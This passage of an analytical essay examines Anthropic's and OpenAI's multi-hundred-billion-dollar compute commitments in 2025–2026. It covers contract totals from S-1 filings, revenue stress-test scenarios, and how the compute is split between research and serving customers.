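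In September, Altman acknowledged that "people will get burned on overinvesting" and added that they also get burned on underinvesting (Newsio, 2025). In a November post covered by CIOL, he wrote that for OpenAI, the risk of having too little compute was "more significant and more likely" than the risk of having too much. He cited features the company had delayed and limits it had placed on users. Large projects take years, so waiting for the revenue before starting them would delay the compute. He expected new income from consumer devices, from selling cloud computing and from AI that does science, though he conceded in a podcast quoted by Slashdot, "We might screw it up." He rejected a government bailout if the investment failed.

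The economics of ordering stock give Altman some support. In Amodei's example, a dollar of compute brings in three dollars of sales, so each dollar of compute a company lacks costs it two dollars of profit, while each idle dollar of compute costs it one. A buyer who wants the highest average profit should therefore order enough to meet about the 67th percentile of demand, or 2/(2 + 1). Amodei's much greater caution makes sense if one bad forecast can bankrupt the company, because a bankrupt company can't benefit from a strategy that is profitable on average. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether a shortfall in demand would only lose OpenAI money or would bankrupt it.

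By spring 2026, Amodei's caution seemed to have left Anthropic short of compute. Dylan Patel, of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in March that it had put Anthropic in a worse position than OpenAI just as Anthropic's revenue was surging. In April, OpenAI's revenue chief called Anthropic's failure to secure enough compute a "strategic mistake" that was already showing in its products, according to The Decoder. OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in 2025 against an estimated 1.4 for Anthropic, and that in 2027 it would have somewhat over ten against Anthropic's seven or eight, The Edge Singapore reported. OpenAI had an interest in persuading investors that it was ahead, but Anthropic did grow faster in 2026 than it had planned for. By OpenAI's figures, the gap in 2025 was modest, which supports Amodei's remark in February that Anthropic was buying an amount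 "comparable" to the biggest players.

OpenAI has since changed its targets twice. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030, and in July a private presentation put compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The two figures may cover different categories of spending. Over five years the July figure averages $171 billion a year, close to the pace of the original $1.4 trillion plan, so the apparent cutback lasted about five months. The presentation forecast that revenue would grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, with a total cash outflow of $278 billion over that period.

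That outflow is much smaller than the spending partly because partners finance a large share of the building. They also carry part of the risk. Oracle has roughly $300 billion under contract in AIStockWire's November count, all of it from OpenAI. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figure of about $70 billion that had been circulating. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell 6% that day and those of CoreWeave, another supplier, fell 8%, but cautions that the timing doesn't prove the revenue report caused the falls.

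In the same November count, OpenAI had $730.4 billion of signed contracts, only about 9% more than Anthropic. The documents for $688 billion of that don't disclose whether OpenAI can cancel, so outsiders can't tell how badly a poor year would hurt it. OpenAI has not collapsed as of December 2026, but Amodei's warning of collapse was about companies that would need $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028.

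## How the commitments grew to $900 billion in 2026

Anthropic grew faster in 2026 than it had planned, whereas Amodei had feared that it would grow more slowly. In May he said that the company had planned for growth of up to tenfold a year but had grown at an annualised rate of eightyfold in the first quarter. Annualising assumes that one quarter's growth continues for four, so eightyfold means that the business roughly tripled in three months. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes CNBC's figure of 132% for the growth in booked revenue that quarter, which annualises to about 29-fold, so Amodei was presumably describing growth in the run rate.

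Anthropic ran short of compute and limited how much its customers could use Claude. It had at times asked cloud providers for more capacity than they were willing to supply, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). So it rented compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion this way in the third quarter. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion that quarter, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter.

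Part of that loss came from $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's operating margin, excluding those charges and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the short-term compute. Four percentage points of $17 billion is about $0.7 billion, a rough estimate of what ordering too little compute cost Anthropic in one quarter, not counting any customers who went elsewhere. That is far less than the losses Amodei imagined from ordering too much.

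### The new contracts

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and could add up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). At Amodei's estimate of $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, $100 billion would pay for the full 5 gigawatts for one to two years. The money could last longer because Amazon's own chips may be cheaper and the capacity will probably arrive gradually, but Anthropic would pay well over $100 billion if it used all 5 gigawatts for long.

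The same month, Anthropic agreed with Google and the chip designer Broadcom that Broadcom would supply about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027 through 2031. The investment firm InterCapital valued the Amazon, Google–Broadcom and SpaceX deals at about $145 billion in total, but Amazon's $100 billion and SpaceX's $45 billion account for all of that, so the total includes nothing for the TPUs. Anthropic disclosed the missing prices in its S-1. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts about $161 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems obtained through Broadcom, plus about $115 billion for Google's cloud service. A week later, Anthropic raised the cloud figure to $121.3 billion.

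The SpaceX arrangement also grew from the $1.25 billion a month agreed in May. By October, a series of deals had given Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029, Forlini reports. Leaving would cost Anthropic money, even on 90 days' notice. When the arrangement was smaller, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3–5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service.

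Around the end of September, Anthropic began signing contracts for what it calls Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure. Partners find the land and power, provide the buildings and run the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, or about $25 billion a year, before interest. Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion of financing.

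Anthropic expects the new capacity to replace its expensive short-term compute and to reduce its dependence on cloud companies that compete with it. In exchange, it gives up the option to stop renting compute if sales fall.

### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic's S-1, published on 26 October, left the figure for total commitments blank. The sentence read "more than $" followed by a space, according to *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). Reporters added up the individual contracts themselves and made different choices about what to include. In September, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) had put the figure at $518 billion.

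| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $441.7 billion | Contracts that Anthropic cannot cancel, without data-centre leases | AIStockWire |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud contracts | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion starting in 2026–27, plus $125–150 billion starting in 2028–31 | Forlini |
| $671.5 billion | All signed contracts except data-centre leases | AIStockWire |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud contracts and chip leases | Kahn |
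| About $800 billion | Sums that Anthropic disclosed for its compute partners | Parekh |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases, in the amendment of 2 November | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | The same, in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

The lowest and highest totals are therefore compatible. The lowest is more useful for judging what Anthropic would owe if it wanted to get out of its commitments, and the highest for judging how much compute it plans to use. The final total also includes a small amount unrelated to compute.

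Forlini probably misdated the $417 billion in commitments, since her signing date of 31 December 2025 does not fit Anthropic's accounts. A company's annual accounts usually mention large contracts signed after the year ended, with wording such as "subsequent to December 31, 2025". Forlini probably mistook the date in such a phrase for the signing date. If so, Anthropic made these commitments during 2026, which fits the dates of the Amazon, Broadcom and SpaceX deals.

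The payments stretch over almost two decades. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of the $900.9 billion to fall due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045. The risk is greatest before 2031, because the later payments, spread evenly, would be about $30 billion a year, less than half of Anthropic's current annual revenue.

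### Could Anthropic pay in a bad year?

The $451.6 billion covers four and a quarter years, an average of about $106 billion a year. Third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion. Revenue would need to grow steadily from that level by about 22% a year for its total through 2030 to equal the compute commitments.

That calculation leaves out Anthropic's other costs. In the first half of 2026, staff, sales and other costs were about 35% of revenue in Anthropic's adjusted accounts, which exclude share-based pay and donated shares. If that share holds, Anthropic needs an average of about $164 billion of revenue a year, and the required growth rises to about 45% a year. Revenue would then be running at about $320 billion a year by the end of 2030. Anthropic would also have to pay interest and the cost of any new contracts, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it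 has signed for.

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit on 30 September, which makes a bad year easier to survive. It offered 801.4 million new shares at an estimated $70–78 each in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November. At the middle of that range, the sale would raise about $59 billion before fees and bring the total to about $206 billion. Existing shareholders were offering another 23.6 million shares, but Anthropic gets nothing from those. EconoTimes reported a separate $26 billion share placement, with trading due to begin on 19 November.

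The table below shows the results of four revenue paths, each starting from $68 billion a year. The assumptions are that Anthropic raises the $59 billion, that other costs stay at 35% of revenue, and that compute bills are $70.7 billion in the first year and about $117 billion a year afterwards.

| Revenue after September 2026 | Shortfall in the first year | What happens to the $206 billion reserve |
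|---|---|---|
| Grows 45% a year | $18 billion | Falls by about $64 billion, then recovers by the end of 2030 |
| Grows 13% a year | $24 billion | Runs out at the end of 2030 |
| Stays flat | $27 billion | Runs out in early 2030 |
| Halves at once and stays there | $49 billion | Runs out in mid-2029 |

Anthropic could therefore survive any of these paths for more than two years, even if revenue halved. The $26 billion placement would add a few months in the worst two cases. Anthropic has not published the forecast needed to tell whether its commitments meet Amodei's 10th-percentile rule. They would meet it through 2030 if revenue in that near-worst-case forecast grows about 13% a year, but not if it stalls, unless the company can cut costs or renegotiate.

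These paths are optimistic about Anthropic's position in some ways. Part of the reserve is a credit line, which Anthropic would have to repay. Staff and research costs would not automatically halve if sales did. Missing some payments could also put Anthropic in default on other contracts, so trouble might start before the money ran out. But Anthropic can partly cancel $218 billion of its contracts, and it would have time to cut spending.

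Growth could stall because customers are free to leave. As of June, they had promised Anthropic $10.8 billion, a little over 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. So far, existing customers have increased their spending. Net revenue retention was about 900% in September, according to Rijo, meaning that these customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. But price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and further cuts could slow growth even if customers used Claude more.

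### Is this the gamble Amodei condemned?

Critics think Anthropic has taken the kind of risk that Amodei accused rivals of taking when he spoke of them "YOLOing". Prior (2026), in *Anthropic's $895 Billion Compute Gamble Casts Shadow Over Imminent $100 Billion IPO*, reports that analysts see a potential junk credit rating, which indicates a substantial risk that a company will default on its debts. Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, whom Tsai quotes, expects Anthropic to burn through large amounts of cash for the foreseeable future. He also objects that much of its compute comes from its competitors.

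The counterargument is that Anthropic's revenue grew before it made the commitments. The company signed the Amazon deal after its business had tripled in a quarter, and it started Anthropic Direct after its revenue run rate had passed $47 billion. Parekh calculates that Anthropic's compute spending also fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Over the year to that quarter, revenue grew by 1,368% and compute costs by 300%.

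This is a good defence of the purchases up to the summer, but a weaker one of the contracts signed since, which again depend on revenue Anthropic does not yet have. Compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or $22.4 billion annualised, while its commitments for the next year come to $70.7 billion. To keep compute at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, it would need about $147 billion of revenue in that year, more than twice its annualised third-quarter revenue. It would easily reach that if revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter. But growth was down from 144% in the second quarter, and Anthropic expects it to slow further.

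Relative to revenue, Anthropic's commitments are still much smaller than the ones Amodei described. Its average yearly bill through 2030 is about 1.6 times its annualised revenue. OpenAI's November 2025 plan came to nearly nine times OpenAI's revenue, and the purchase in Amodei's bankruptcy example was a hundred times Anthropic's revenue. A one-year delay in growth ruined the company in that example, but it would cost Anthropic only tens of billions of dollars, which it has. The critics are right that Anthropic now depends on growth and on investors' money, but they have not shown that it has dropped its policy of preparing for a bad year.

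### What the compute is for

Anthropic spends more on developing future models than on running current ones for customers. Kahn reports first-half spending of $9.7 billion on research and development and $2.4 billion on serving customers. These figures can't both be for compute alone, because they add up to $12.1 billion and Franzen reports that all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in that period. The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development budget, including staff.

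If all of the $2.4 billion was for compute, about $6.5 billion was left, mostly for research. In that case, research took roughly 73% of compute spending, rather than the 80% that Kahn's figures imply. The correction also means that Anthropic's revenue in the first half could have been 45% lower, rather than about a quarter lower, and still covered the compute bill.

The split may not last, since Anthropic can move work between chips and suppliers as demand changes. But it matters for interpreting the purchases, because a company that only wanted to serve today's customers would need far less compute than Anthropic uses. However, any company competing to sell the best model also has to pay for research.

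Anthropic wants that research to lead to what it called in the S-1 a "country of geniuses in a data center". Mowshowitz says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI does the work of improving AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. In the 2 November amendment, the company added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Anthropic can be sued if the filing misleads investors, although the warning about faster progress is also there to protect it from such lawsuits.

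In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that recent gains had come mostly from algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability out of the same compute. Most Claude models released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Both points complicated the case for buying so much compute, though Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

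Both statements can be true because finding a better algorithm can take much more compute than using it in one training run. For a rough calculation, suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent. A training run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. The $6.5 billion left for research in the first half would have paid for more than 40 such runs. Anthropic released far fewer models than that, so most of the money probably went to experiments, unreleased models and AI agents that help with the research.

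Better algorithms could also make the long leases a burden. If each chip does more useful work every year, competitors can offer the same quality with fewer chips and cut their prices, while Anthropic keeps paying the rents it agreed to in 2026. Anthropic would then need customers to find enough new uses for the cheaper AI, or its own researchers to make good use of the spare chips. The forecast of powerful AI matters most to the second possibility, because a company that expects AI to do research can use almost any amount of compute, provided it can pay the rent until the results earn money.
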